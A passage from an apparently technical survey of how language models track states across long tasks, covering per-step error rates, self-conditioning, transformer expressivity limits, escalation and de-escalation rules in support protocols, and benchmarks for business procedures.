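Averaging strong and weak models together can make the error rate per step appear to fall on longer procedures, even when each model's rate is constant. In the fourth row, where every model has a constant rate, the weaker models fail almost every long procedure, so the average at 95 steps comes almost entirely from the stronger ones. This probably explains the pattern in the averages for the 15 models, since their scores vary widely.

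The last row represents failures unrelated to the number of steps, such as copying the sample answer or using the wrong format. These probably contribute too. Olmo-3-7B-Think got 2.0% of the problems right and OpenThinker2, also with 7 billion parameters, got 49.0%, and it would be surprising if they differed that much in their ability to add and subtract. Either explanation can be made to fit two numbers, so the fit doesn't show which is right. Deciding between them would require a separate curve for each model, restricted to outputs with a readable answer.

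Some individual models seem to make more errors per step as a task gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet repetitive tasks, such as series of arithmetic problems, and recorded how often the whole output was correct. This share stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped, which the study calls an "accuracy cliff". If the error rate per step were constant, the share would fall fastest at the start. However, a constant rate also looks like a cliff when length is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the shape of the graph alone doesn't show that the error rate rises.

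### Self-conditioning on earlier mistakes

A model might get worse during a running-sum task because the text gets longer or because it increasingly contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues gave models artificial records of earlier turns in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored transition accuracy, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

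Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

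Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but not histories that contained errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Thinking before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With thinking on, accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained these models to favor correct results over likely continuations. Another is that the interface removed their earlier thinking from the history. Their new thinking did not refer to the earlier answers, so those answers may have had little influence. In the support protocol, the equivalent would be to count the complaints in the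 customer's messages again instead of relying on an earlier tally.

Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning, even when the artificial history contained matching reasoning.
- Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.
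- Taking a majority vote among many short answers brought only a small improvement.
- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. A running sum allows this because the last total contains everything that matters, but in a support chat the same deletion could remove the first complaint.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled it. In these failures, the agent typically repeated an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of one. Nobody rewrote the histories to test whether the agent would then succeed, so the percentages are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment. Drift, the gradual loss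 of compliance in ordinary conversations, may also have other causes.

Thinking also increased the number of steps a model could execute in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number of words whose values each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.9999 per step. These models date from 2025. The task also does not require a model to carry a state from one step to the next, because a list of numbers can be added in any order.

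### Simulating state machines

Other experiments replace the arithmetic with rules for changing a state. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 3 model did much worse once a problem contained two updates. GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 model stayed acceptably accurate over more updates, particularly when they reasoned in writing. Nearly all the models were close to perfect when there were no updates, so they could interpret the question. The study also includes a useful baseline that ignores every update and answers from the initial state. Similarly, a support agent that never left its "normal service" state would look good if most of the test customers were calm.

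In *WMIP* (2026), models had to track the changing values of several entities and then report one of them. Across all models, accuracy was 84.9% on single arithmetic steps but 31.7% on the tracking task. Tracking accuracy was 44.4% with 3 updates and 0.8% with 100, and most of the wrong answers were in the correct format. These update counts include changes to other entities, which the model had to ignore. The results provide little evidence about the strongest models, because most of the models tested came from the Granite, Llama and Falcon families, and all 140 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses in the test that varied length were cut off before the end.

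*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) had models simulate automata, a class of abstract machines that includes finite state machines. Models generally interpreted the rules correctly but were worse at applying them one after another. One of the main failures was "state tracking collapse", in which the model loses track of the current state during a long run and then makes a wrong transition or stops early.

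The most informative test of recent models is StateBench, a benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It gives a model a series of changes to between 2 and 16 variables and asks for their final values. There are four levels of difficulty, which depend on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Example | What determines the final value |
|---|---|---|
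| Set once | x = 4, with no later change | The only assignment |
| Overwrite | x = 4, and later x = 2 | The latest assignment |
| Change by its own value | x = x + 5 | Every change since the last overwrite |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | The history of both variables |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026, did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Inputs of that length probably contain hundreds of changes or more, based on the benchmark's overall ratio of tokens to changes.

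The difference between the levels fits their sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which a different value could change the final result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for problems with overwriting and 0.76 for problems in which a variable's new value depends on its old one. A model can search for the latest assignment and ignore the rest when a variable is overwritten, but when each change builds on the last, one mistake anywhere in the chain can make the answer wrong.

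### What transformers can compute with and without written steps

Some of these limits follow from the models' design. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. The number is the same for ten state changes as for ten thousand, so unless a model writes out intermediate steps, it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the limits of transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps. If their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, a common assumption in this field, they can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The class includes counting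 and keeping a total.

TC⁰ probably doesn't include every finite state machine. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game as an example of the hardest kind of state tracking, because every swap changes what the later swaps mean. This kind is as hard as anything in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which nobody has proved, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems at every length without writing down intermediate steps.

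The StateBench paper makes the boundary more precise by proving that, under the same assumption, an idealised transformer can track all the state machines in the first three levels of the paper's hierarchy and no others. In this idealised transformer, each attention operation, which selects earlier text to use, gives equal weight to the best matches and none to the rest. Swaps among five or more items can produce machines outside these levels.

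Written steps remove the limit because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers, and the text can store the state in the meantime. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Problems that include the hardest finite state tracking |
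| Any polynomial in n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time |

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) summarises the earlier proofs behind the third row, and the other rows come from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The results use slightly different idealised transformers. They mean that a model may need more than a few sentences of reasoning to track the state through a long history, but that writing down the state after each event is enough in principle.

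Trained models can fall well short of these limits. The StateBench experiments trained small transformers directly on the benchmark, using sequences of up to 256 changes. Even on the easiest level, the better of two versions worked only up to about ten times that length. Neither version fully learned the hardest level, even at the lengths used in training. Models built on Gated DeltaNet, a design that stores a state and updates it at every token, handled up to 64,000 changes on the first three levels.

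### From toy tasks to conversations

A support protocol is easier than these tests in several ways. It has five states, whereas a running sum can take any number of values, and a chat with forty messages has far fewer events than the StateBench inputs that the models failed on. Real rules don't seem especially difficult either. *RFCLLM* (2026) tested models on the state machines of network protocols. The models reliably chose the next transition when the prompt contained the relevant rules, but they were worse at working backwards to the previous state and worst at finding paths through several states.

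Mistakes can also disappear in a protocol. Suppose a support agent acts as if the conversation were in state 1a when it is really in 0a. After two calm turns, the agent's state and the true state are both 0a, and the error is gone. A wrong running total, by contrast, stays wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. The horizon formula assumes that one error makes the whole run fail, so it is too pessimistic for some protocols.

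Conversations are also harder because they often require interpretation, as when a user makes a complaint, while the toy tasks state every event explicitly, as in "Set light A to teal". Wording matters even in the toy tasks. StateBench expressed the same sequences in six ways, and models with up to 7 billion parameters did much better when the changes concerned "special magic numbers" than when they concerned spreadsheet cells. A score from one format is therefore an unreliable guide to performance in a chat.

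The support protocol is also harder to track than its size suggests. If a customer repeatedly sends one complaint followed by two calm messages, the first round ends in 0b, because calm turns in normal service do not erase the complaint. The second round goes through 1a and 1b and ends in 0a, and the third ends in 0b again. Whether the next complaint requires an identity check thus depends on whether the number of rounds so far is odd or even, which puts the protocol on the third level of the StateBench hierarchy. A transformer can in principle track this without writing anything down, so a failure here would come from what the model had learned, not from the limits of its design.

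Each identity check in the trace marks an entry into caution, so the model can count from the latest check instead of from the beginning of the chat. But if the model made that check at the wrong time, such as one complaint too early, counting from it preserves the mistake. Writing down the count also lets the model avoid starting over. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept a written counter correctly, and contrasts this with an experiment by Pai and Xian in which an unwritten count of rounds became wrong during 196 dependent tool calls.

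The state would be easier to track if a calm turn in normal service cleared the first complaint. Two calm turns in a row would then always lead to 0a unless the handover had already happened, so the model would never need to count complaints from before the latest such pair. The original prose didn't specify whether a calm turn has this effect, so two reasonable readings differ in how much of the conversation the model has to remember. They also affect customers differently, because under the easier rule someone who alternates between complaints and calm messages would never reach a human.

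## Escalating, de-escalating and other changes of state

A model that knows the current state still has to leave it at the right moment. It can get this wrong in four ways, shown here with the support protocol:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed transition | The second complaint arrives and the agent carries on in normal service. |
| False transition | The customer asks a neutral question about a bill and the agent moves to caution. |
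| Early or late transition | The agent hands the customer over one complaint too soon, or one turn after it should have. |
| Asking permission | A complaint in the caution state requires a handover, and the agent asks, "Would you like me to transfer you?" |

Telling these apart requires looking at more than one turn. A handover that comes a turn late looks like a missed transition on the turn when it was due, and like a false one on the next turn. An evaluator can instead pair each required transition with the nearest transition of the same type in the trace and calculate

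d = (turn of the actual transition) − (turn of the required transition)

A negative d means the model moved early, and a positive d means it moved late. A required transition with no partner counts as missed, and an actual transition with no partner counts as false. The evaluator has to decide how many turns apart paired transitions can be. In the earlier eight-turn example, Model A missed its return to normal service on turn 4 and handed the customer over on turn 5 instead of turn 7, so d = −2 for the handover.

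Asking permission often leads to one of the other errors. If the customer says yes, the handover is a turn late, and if the customer ignores the question, the handover may never happen. Asking is an error only when the rule makes the transition automatic. Many policies require consent, for example before an agent changes a booking, so a model may be repeating behavior that is correct elsewhere.

### A tutor that switches between easy and hard questions

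Jin's experiment with a kindergarten maths tutor tests whether a model follows written transition rules. The tutor starts in state 0, where it asks the child to choose between easy problems (state 1) and hard ones (state 2). In states 1 and 2, the tutor asks a question, evaluates the answer, and asks whether the child wants more problems at that level or a change. "MORE" keeps the tutor in the same state and "CHANGE" moves it to the other one.

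Every run used the same 21-turn script and ended at the first violation, so the turn on which a tutor failed completely determined its score:

| Tutor's turn | Student's preceding input | Required behaviour | Score if the tutor fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | Ask for easy or hard | 0/21 = 0.00 |
| 3 | EASY | Ask an easy question | 2/21 = 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | Evaluate, then offer more or change | 4/21 = 0.19 |
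| 7 | more | Ask another easy question | 6/21 = 0.29 |
| 9 | a correct answer | Evaluate, then offer more or change | 8/21 = 0.38 |
| 11 | change | Ask a hard question | 10/21 = 0.48 |
| 13 | a wrong answer | Evaluate, then offer more or change | 12/21 = 0.57 |
| 15 | yes | Repeat the options | 14/21 = 0.67 |
| 17 | what | Repeat the options | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| 19 | change | Ask an easy question | 18/21 = 0.86 |
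| 21 | a correct answer | Evaluate, then offer more or change | 20/21 = 0.95 |

Jin wrote the tutor's prompt at four levels of explicitness. L1 is a few sentences long. L2 adds fixed wording for the evaluation and explains what the two commands do. L3 gives easy and hard problems separate steps, with instructions to stay or jump. L4 adds instructions to wait for the child, the word "MUST", and a list of critical rules.

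Three models ran each prompt 20 times in November 2025, for a total of 240 runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran without thinking and ChatGPT-5 ran with it, both through their public chat websites. Phi4, a much smaller model with 14.7 billion parameters, ran locally. These are the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | ChatGPT-5 | Phi4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.59 (0.16) |
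| L2 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.27) |
| L3 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.28) |
| L4 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.36) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 made no errors in 60 runs at L2 to L4, including when switching to hard problems and back. If the runs were independent, its failure rate on the script is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. At least one model could therefore switch reliably in both directions when the trigger was an explicit command.

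Across models and levels, some tutors responded to "change" by asking, "Do you want to switch to HARD?" instead of switching, and some treated "yes" as a request for more. ChatGPT-5's score fell from 0.90 at L3 to 0.39 at L4 because it rejected "more" as invalid when the prompt had "MORE" in capitals.

Most of that fall could come from a single input. Three perfect L4 runs and 17 that failed on the first "more", each scoring 6/21, would give the L4 mean of 0.39 and standard deviation of 0.26. At L3, 14 perfect runs and six that failed on "yes" would give the mean of 0.90 and standard deviation of 0.16. Other mixtures of runs could produce the same figures.

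### What the tutoring scores measure

A tutor that asks one unnecessary question on turn 11 and does everything else perfectly scores 0.48, lower than the 0.67 for a tutor that fails on turn 15 and would have failed on every later turn. Moving "yes" to the start of the script would change the scores without changing the models. The switch back to easy problems also comes near the end, so the runs that stopped earlier provide no evidence about it.

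The prompts differ in content as well as explicitness. L1 does not specify what "more" and "change" do or ask the tutor to evaluate answers, although the scoring requires both. Only L4 includes the rule to repeat the options after an invalid command, but Jin scored the responses to "yes" and "what" at every level. A tutor at L1, L2 or L3 that treated "yes" as "more" therefore lost a third of the points without breaking any rule in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 sensibly repeated the options at L2 and L3, although no transition rule in those prompts required it.

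The wording of the L4 rule makes ChatGPT-5's low score harder to interpret. The rule defines an invalid command as one that is "not 'MORE' or 'CHANGE'", so a very literal reader would reject "more". A person would probably accept it, and Jin reasonably counts the rejection as a failure. But the drop in score reflects this rule combined with lower-case input, so it is weak evidence that explicit prompts in general make ChatGPT-5 less compliant. Having the student type "MORE", or adding to L4 that capitalisation does not matter, would test this.

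Jin does not report that a second annotator checked the manual scoring. The 20 repetitions used one protocol and one script, so they measure how much a model varies on the same few inputs, not how well it follows transition rules in general. The chat websites may also have added their own instructions.

### When the model chooses its own threshold

In many studies of escalation, the prompt contains no exact rule for the model to follow. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how sure eight models had to be before they acted without a human. The tasks came from records of real human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each prompt included a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with a high credit score. The model made a prediction, then chose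 whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

There is a best policy if the costs are known. Let c_ℓ be the cost of a human's time, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong prediction, and p the probability that the prediction is right. Escalating costs c_ℓ, and acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. The model should therefore escalate when c_ℓ < (1 − p)c_w, which is the same as

p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%.

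The basic prompt included no costs, so the models used thresholds of their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each threshold as the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate stayed above 50% even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

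DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. This is closer to a stated rule, but the model still has to work out the 75% threshold. The table shows how often each model made the best choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
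| Cost information and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation, and it made the best choice at least 98% of the time on all four main datasets, including one not in its training data. When they removed the hint about accuracy, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of four, its accuracy fell to between 48% and 68%. The trained model could easily apply the threshold but had trouble estimating the quantity to compare with it. The equivalent in a support protocol would be a model that can apply the rule that a second complaint requires caution, but has trouble recognising a complaint.

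### Recognising a risk without acting on it

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a human. They built 400 short episodes from 40 invented healthcare scenarios. Each scenario had a clean version and others in which information was missing, outdated or conflicting, or a warning sign arrived after the request. The prompts defined the four actions but left much of the decision to the model's judgement. One author labelled the correct actions and no clinicians reviewed the labels, so the results measure agreement with that author's policy.

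A second version of the prompt had a checklist of risks and a warning that missing an escalation was worse than escalating unnecessarily. With this prompt, the five models still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. They almost never escalated unnecessarily. These are what they did in the 100 test episodes that required escalation:

| Model | Answered | Asked for clarification | Abstained | Escalated |
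|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 10% | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 29% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8% | 70% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 44% | 4% | 52% |

In one episode, a patient requested a refill of thyroid medication and then reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma-3-4B named these as symptoms of excess thyroid hormone, but asked for clarification instead of making the transition they should have triggered. Like asking for permission, this delayed an action that was already due.

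The checklist lowered Gemma-3-4B's share of correct escalations from 64% to 52%, as the model more often asked questions instead of escalating, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's share from 52% to 68%. A general instruction to be careful doesn't specify which of several careful actions to take. All five models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest systems behave.

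Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing some of the models' judgement with software that searched for warning phrases. This reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but the systems now escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that did not require it. A pattern meant to detect a numb arm matched "pharmacy, lot number", which contains both "arm" and "numb". When they reworded 30 warning phrases, for example by changing "shortness of breath" to "dyspnea", the software recognised none of them. A keyword is a reliable trigger only if the protocol can require users to type it.

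The direction of the errors varies between studies. These models rarely escalated when they shouldn't, but Llama 3.3 70B escalated most of the time in *Act or Escalate?*. In MANTRA's customer-service domains, the most common forbidden call was an unnecessary transfer to a human. The available options may explain part of the difference. In the healthcare episodes, a cautious model could ask a question, while in *Act or Escalate?* it could only escalate.

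### Grading another agent's escalation

The escalation task in *SCOPE* has a precise written rule, but the models applying it are judges. They read a finished conversation and decide whether the agent's last reply was correct, given that three repeats of the same unresolved request require a transfer to a human. The 286 test conversations combine the two possible requirements with the two possible actions almost equally:

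| | Agent escalated | Agent did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation required | 74 | 69 |
| Escalation not required | 70 | 73 |

Because of this balance, a judge that always answered that escalation was required, or always answered that it wasn't, would be right in exactly half of the conversations. GPT-5.4-nano's 56% on the undivided policy was therefore only slightly better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 69% in the same condition and 95% when it answered smaller questions and ordinary code combined the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% on the undivided policy, even with extended reasoning.

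One of the near misses shows why counting repeats is difficult. A customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. In a second message, the customer says that the tracking page shows someone at the address signed for the parcel, but that it never arrived, and asks for the refund again. In a third, the customer adds that nobody there has it and repeats the request. The second message does not count as a repeat, because it changes the case from a late parcel to a disputed delivery, so the agent was right not to escalate. An intermediate version of the grading program counted it as a repeat because it checked whether the new information changed what the customer needed, which is a narrower test than the policy's test of whether it changed the situation.

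Accuracy as a judge doesn't show how often the same model would escalate correctly as an agent. The judge answers a direct question about escalation after the conversation ends, whereas an agent has to consider the rule at every turn, without a reminder, while also trying to solve the customer's problem.

### Few direct tests of de-escalation

Most published escalation rules don't cover de-escalation. The telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires a transfer to a human "if and only if" the agent's available actions cannot handle the request, so a test can count both missed and unnecessary transfers. The agent must also try to resolve the issue first, which makes an early transfer an error, and a transfer is final. The triage agent for distressed bank customers in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) achieved precision and recall above 90% on handovers, but it also has no rule for returning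 to normal service afterwards.

Studies of crises often use "de-escalation" to mean calming a person or a conflict. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) grades replies to people in a mental health crisis on a five-point scale, and a good reply includes offering de-escalation. The scale also penalises treating someone as in crisis when they are not. This resembles a false transition, but there are no states to return from. In the war games of *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), de-escalatory actions are peaceful moves a model chooses for its country. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose hostility rises over five phases, but the chatbots have no protocol to follow.

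The closest evidence on a written de-escalation rule comes from *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training simulator for couples therapists. The simulator used GPT-4o-mini to choose the current stage of a session from six options, including escalation and de-escalation. The prompt included rules for changing stages, such as moving from escalation to de-escalation if the therapist calms the couple, validates their feelings or reframes the conflict. It also listed the earlier stages, so the model did not have to work them out.

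In a pilot with five therapists, the escalation stage sometimes lasted too long, so Wang and colleagues added a software rule that forces de-escalation after two consecutive turns in escalation. The pilot suggests that the model was slow to leave that stage but does not establish it. The therapists may have failed to calm the simulated couple, in which case staying in escalation was correct.

Wang and colleagues later compared the system's stages with human labels on a sample of 30 conversation segments from the main study, spread across six stages. The system identified every case of escalation and 85% of the cases of de-escalation. That difference is consistent with a model that is slow to de-escalate, but the sample was small. The software rule was also active, so the 85% does not measure only how well the model followed the prompt.

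### Systems that leave the return to software

Other designers have put the return in code from the start. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a controller meant to keep a model calm when a user attacks it. A small model rates each message for intensity, I, from 0 to 1 and for valence, v, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The controller then updates a number called arousal:

new arousal = old arousal + g × I × max(0, −v) − d

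Here g and d are fixed constants, and the controller keeps the result within set limits. When the user stops being hostile, the middle term is zero and arousal falls by d each turn until it reaches its lower limit. The main model receives only the resulting instruction, for example to respond to the evidence and ignore the hostility.

Sharma tested this with ten-turn scripts, some of which end with three turns of apology and cooperation. The controller's arousal rose and fell as intended with all four models. But the formula guarantees the fall once the ratings turn friendly, so this mainly confirms that the software and the ratings worked. The models in the comparison group had an ordinary assistant prompt with no rule about returning to normal, so their behaviour does not show whether they would have obeyed one.

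In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a separate classifier checks every message, and software keeps the escalation guidance in force over several turns instead of restarting it each time. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) counts requests for a human and resets the state when the topic changes. A model can propose a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. Specifying the reset is useful because, without it, a prompt leaves unclear whether two complaints about different problems should be counted together.

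Software can also make de-escalation harder than escalation. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a monitor that moves from "Safe" to "Watch" when a reliability score falls to 85 or below, and back only when it rises to 88 or above. This gap, called hysteresis, stops the system from switching back and forth over small changes. A person must approve recovery from the most severe state. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents with no memory of earlier concern about a patient either escalated prematurely or stayed inactive for a long time, and that hysteresis led to relatively early and more decisive escalation.

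None of this shows that models can't follow a de-escalation rule in a prompt, because the designers may have had other reasons to use code. For example, the reliability monitor has to produce a score at least once a minute, and its documentation cites the unpredictable delay of language models as a reason to avoid them.

### A test that measures both directions

The support protocol would be a poor basis for comparing escalation with de-escalation, because complaints accumulate while calm turns have to be consecutive. A model could do worse in one direction only because of this difference in counting. A fairer protocol would have two states and the same counting rule in both directions. Two complaints in a row would move the conversation from normal to caution, and two calm messages in a row would move it back. The prompt could specify the starting state, so that testing the return to normal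 would not require a longer history.

Each real trigger then needs a near miss that looks similar but should leave the state unchanged:

| Starting state | Messages | Correct final state | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | complaint, complaint | Caution | Escalation |
| Caution | calm, calm | Normal | De-escalation |
| Normal | complaint, calm, complaint | Normal | Resetting the complaint count |
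| Caution | calm, complaint, calm | Caution | Resetting the calm count |
| Normal | complaint, "I was furious last week, but that's sorted now" | Normal | A calm message with angry words |
| Caution | calm, "Thanks, but it still doesn't work" | Caution | A complaint with polite words |

A numerical version would remove the need to interpret the messages. Under the reliability monitor's thresholds, a score of 86 leaves the system in "Safe" if it was already in "Safe" and in "Watch" if it was already in "Watch", so a model that looked only at the latest score could not get both cases right.

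To find the cause of an error, the evaluator could run each conversation in four conditions: with and without a note of the current state, and with and without a label on each message. If a model de-escalates correctly only when the messages have labels, it probably has trouble recognising calm messages. If it does so only with the note, it more likely has trouble keeping track of the state. If errors remain with both the note and the labels, this suggests that the model misunderstands the rule or doesn't act on it.

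A model may return to normal service without showing it in its reply. To detect this, the evaluator can again probe a copy of the conversation, this time with a request that the model should handle differently in the two states, such as a refund that requires an identity check only in the caution state. The evaluator should count the model's requests for permission separately, and the simulated customer should ignore them so that the trace shows whether the model goes ahead without an answer.

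A simple score for each direction is the share of real triggers on which the model changed state, minus the share of near misses on which it did. A model that always or never changes state scores zero. If a model escalates on 95% of real triggers and 20% of near misses, and de-escalates on 60% of real triggers and 5% of near misses, it scores 0.75 for escalating and 0.55 for de-escalating. It is better at escalating overall, but it also escalates too easily, which the hit rates alone would not show.

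The test would need far more than Jin's 20 runs per condition. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 independent conversations in each direction, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using a judge model would increase that number. *SIT-Eval* recommends checking that a judge is more than 85% accurate on each rule before using it. If a judge is wrong 15% of the time, whether or not the model followed the rule, a real difference of 10 percentage points appears as only 7, and the test needs at least twice as many conversations.

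## Choosing the right branch in business procedures

In the support protocol, every trigger arrives in a message from the customer. A company's standard operating procedure (SOP), the written instructions its staff or software must follow, often requires the agent to do something before it can tell which branch applies. In a bank procedure from *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, an agent may cancel a credit card only if the user exists, has logged in, has given the account's administrator password and owes nothing on the card. To check the debt, the agent must call a tool that returns the card's balance, which it may do only for a logged-in user. In the state machine, tool results belong to the input set Σ, so an agent that skips a call is missing an input and can only guess the next state.

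Exceptions can also appear far from the step they modify. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to prioritise step 9 over step 3 if a customer's query involves both. The paper found that models often apply the general rule in step 3 and overlook the more specific one. Its procedures average 5,040 tokens, so a rule and its exception can be pages apart.

The wording of a procedure may also be unclear. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a clinic's procedure for registering patients. One step requires staff to verify insurance coverage three to seven days before the appointment, and a later one requires them to verify insurance information before check-in. Neither step specifies how to do this, or whether the later check is necessary if the earlier one succeeded, though an experienced receptionist would know.

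The names of these benchmarks are easy to confuse. SOP-Bench, with a hyphen, is Amazon's. SOPBench, without one, is the current name of AgentOrca.

### One branch from condition to final action

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a benchmark in which every procedure is a graph. Each node is a task with its own tools, and the result of a tool call determines the next node. At the risk-assessment node in the loan procedure, the agent must call a risk tool with the applicant's ID and financial status. The agent goes to node 7 if the tool returns "acceptable" and to node 8 if it returns "high".

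Balaji and colleagues also show a branch that GPT-4o got wrong, in a telecom procedure that begins with verifying the customer and continues with checking for a service outage:

| Part of the branch | In the telecom conversation |
|---|---|
| Condition | Verification of the customer has succeeded |
| Required tool call | The customer verification tool |
| Result | An internal server error |
| Correct branch | Make none of the later calls |
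| Correct final action | Tell the customer that the agent cannot continue |
| What GPT-4o did | Told the customer about an outage in their area |

Before this mistake, the agent had told the customer that it could not complete the verification. The customer replied, "That's okay", and asked about outages in Downtown. GPT-4o therefore took the wrong branch even though the conversation already showed that verification was incomplete. The mistake is harmless here because an outage in a neighbourhood isn't private information, but it would have mattered more if the customer had asked about a bill.

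A language model wrote the ten candidate graphs, and five contact-centre agents reviewed them. All five agents approved four of the graphs, and Balaji and colleagues used three, for online shopping, loans and telecom. GPT-4o played the customer in 703 conversations. In some of these everything worked, in others a tool failed, and in the rest the customer lacked a necessary piece of information.

The score for a conversation is

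(number of correct arguments) / (number of expected arguments)

if the agent made exactly the expected tool calls in the expected order, and 0 otherwise. These are the averages when the whole procedure was in the prompt:

| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
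| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.256 |

Newer models have superseded all four, but the pattern in the top two rows is still informative. When everything works, an agent can score well by doing what the customer asks, because the simulated customer requests the steps in order. In the other conversations, the agent has to notice that it should stop.

Errors by the simulated customer may explain part of the low score for missing information. In one conversation, the customer was supposed to have no payment method, but GPT-4o, which played the customer, made one up when the agent asked. The agent then reasonably made a call to validate the order, which the expected sequence did not include.

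JourneyBench's graphs contain no cycles, so a conversation can never return to an earlier node. The graphs therefore cannot represent de-escalation rules, such as the support protocol's return to normal service.

### Wide procedures and deep procedures

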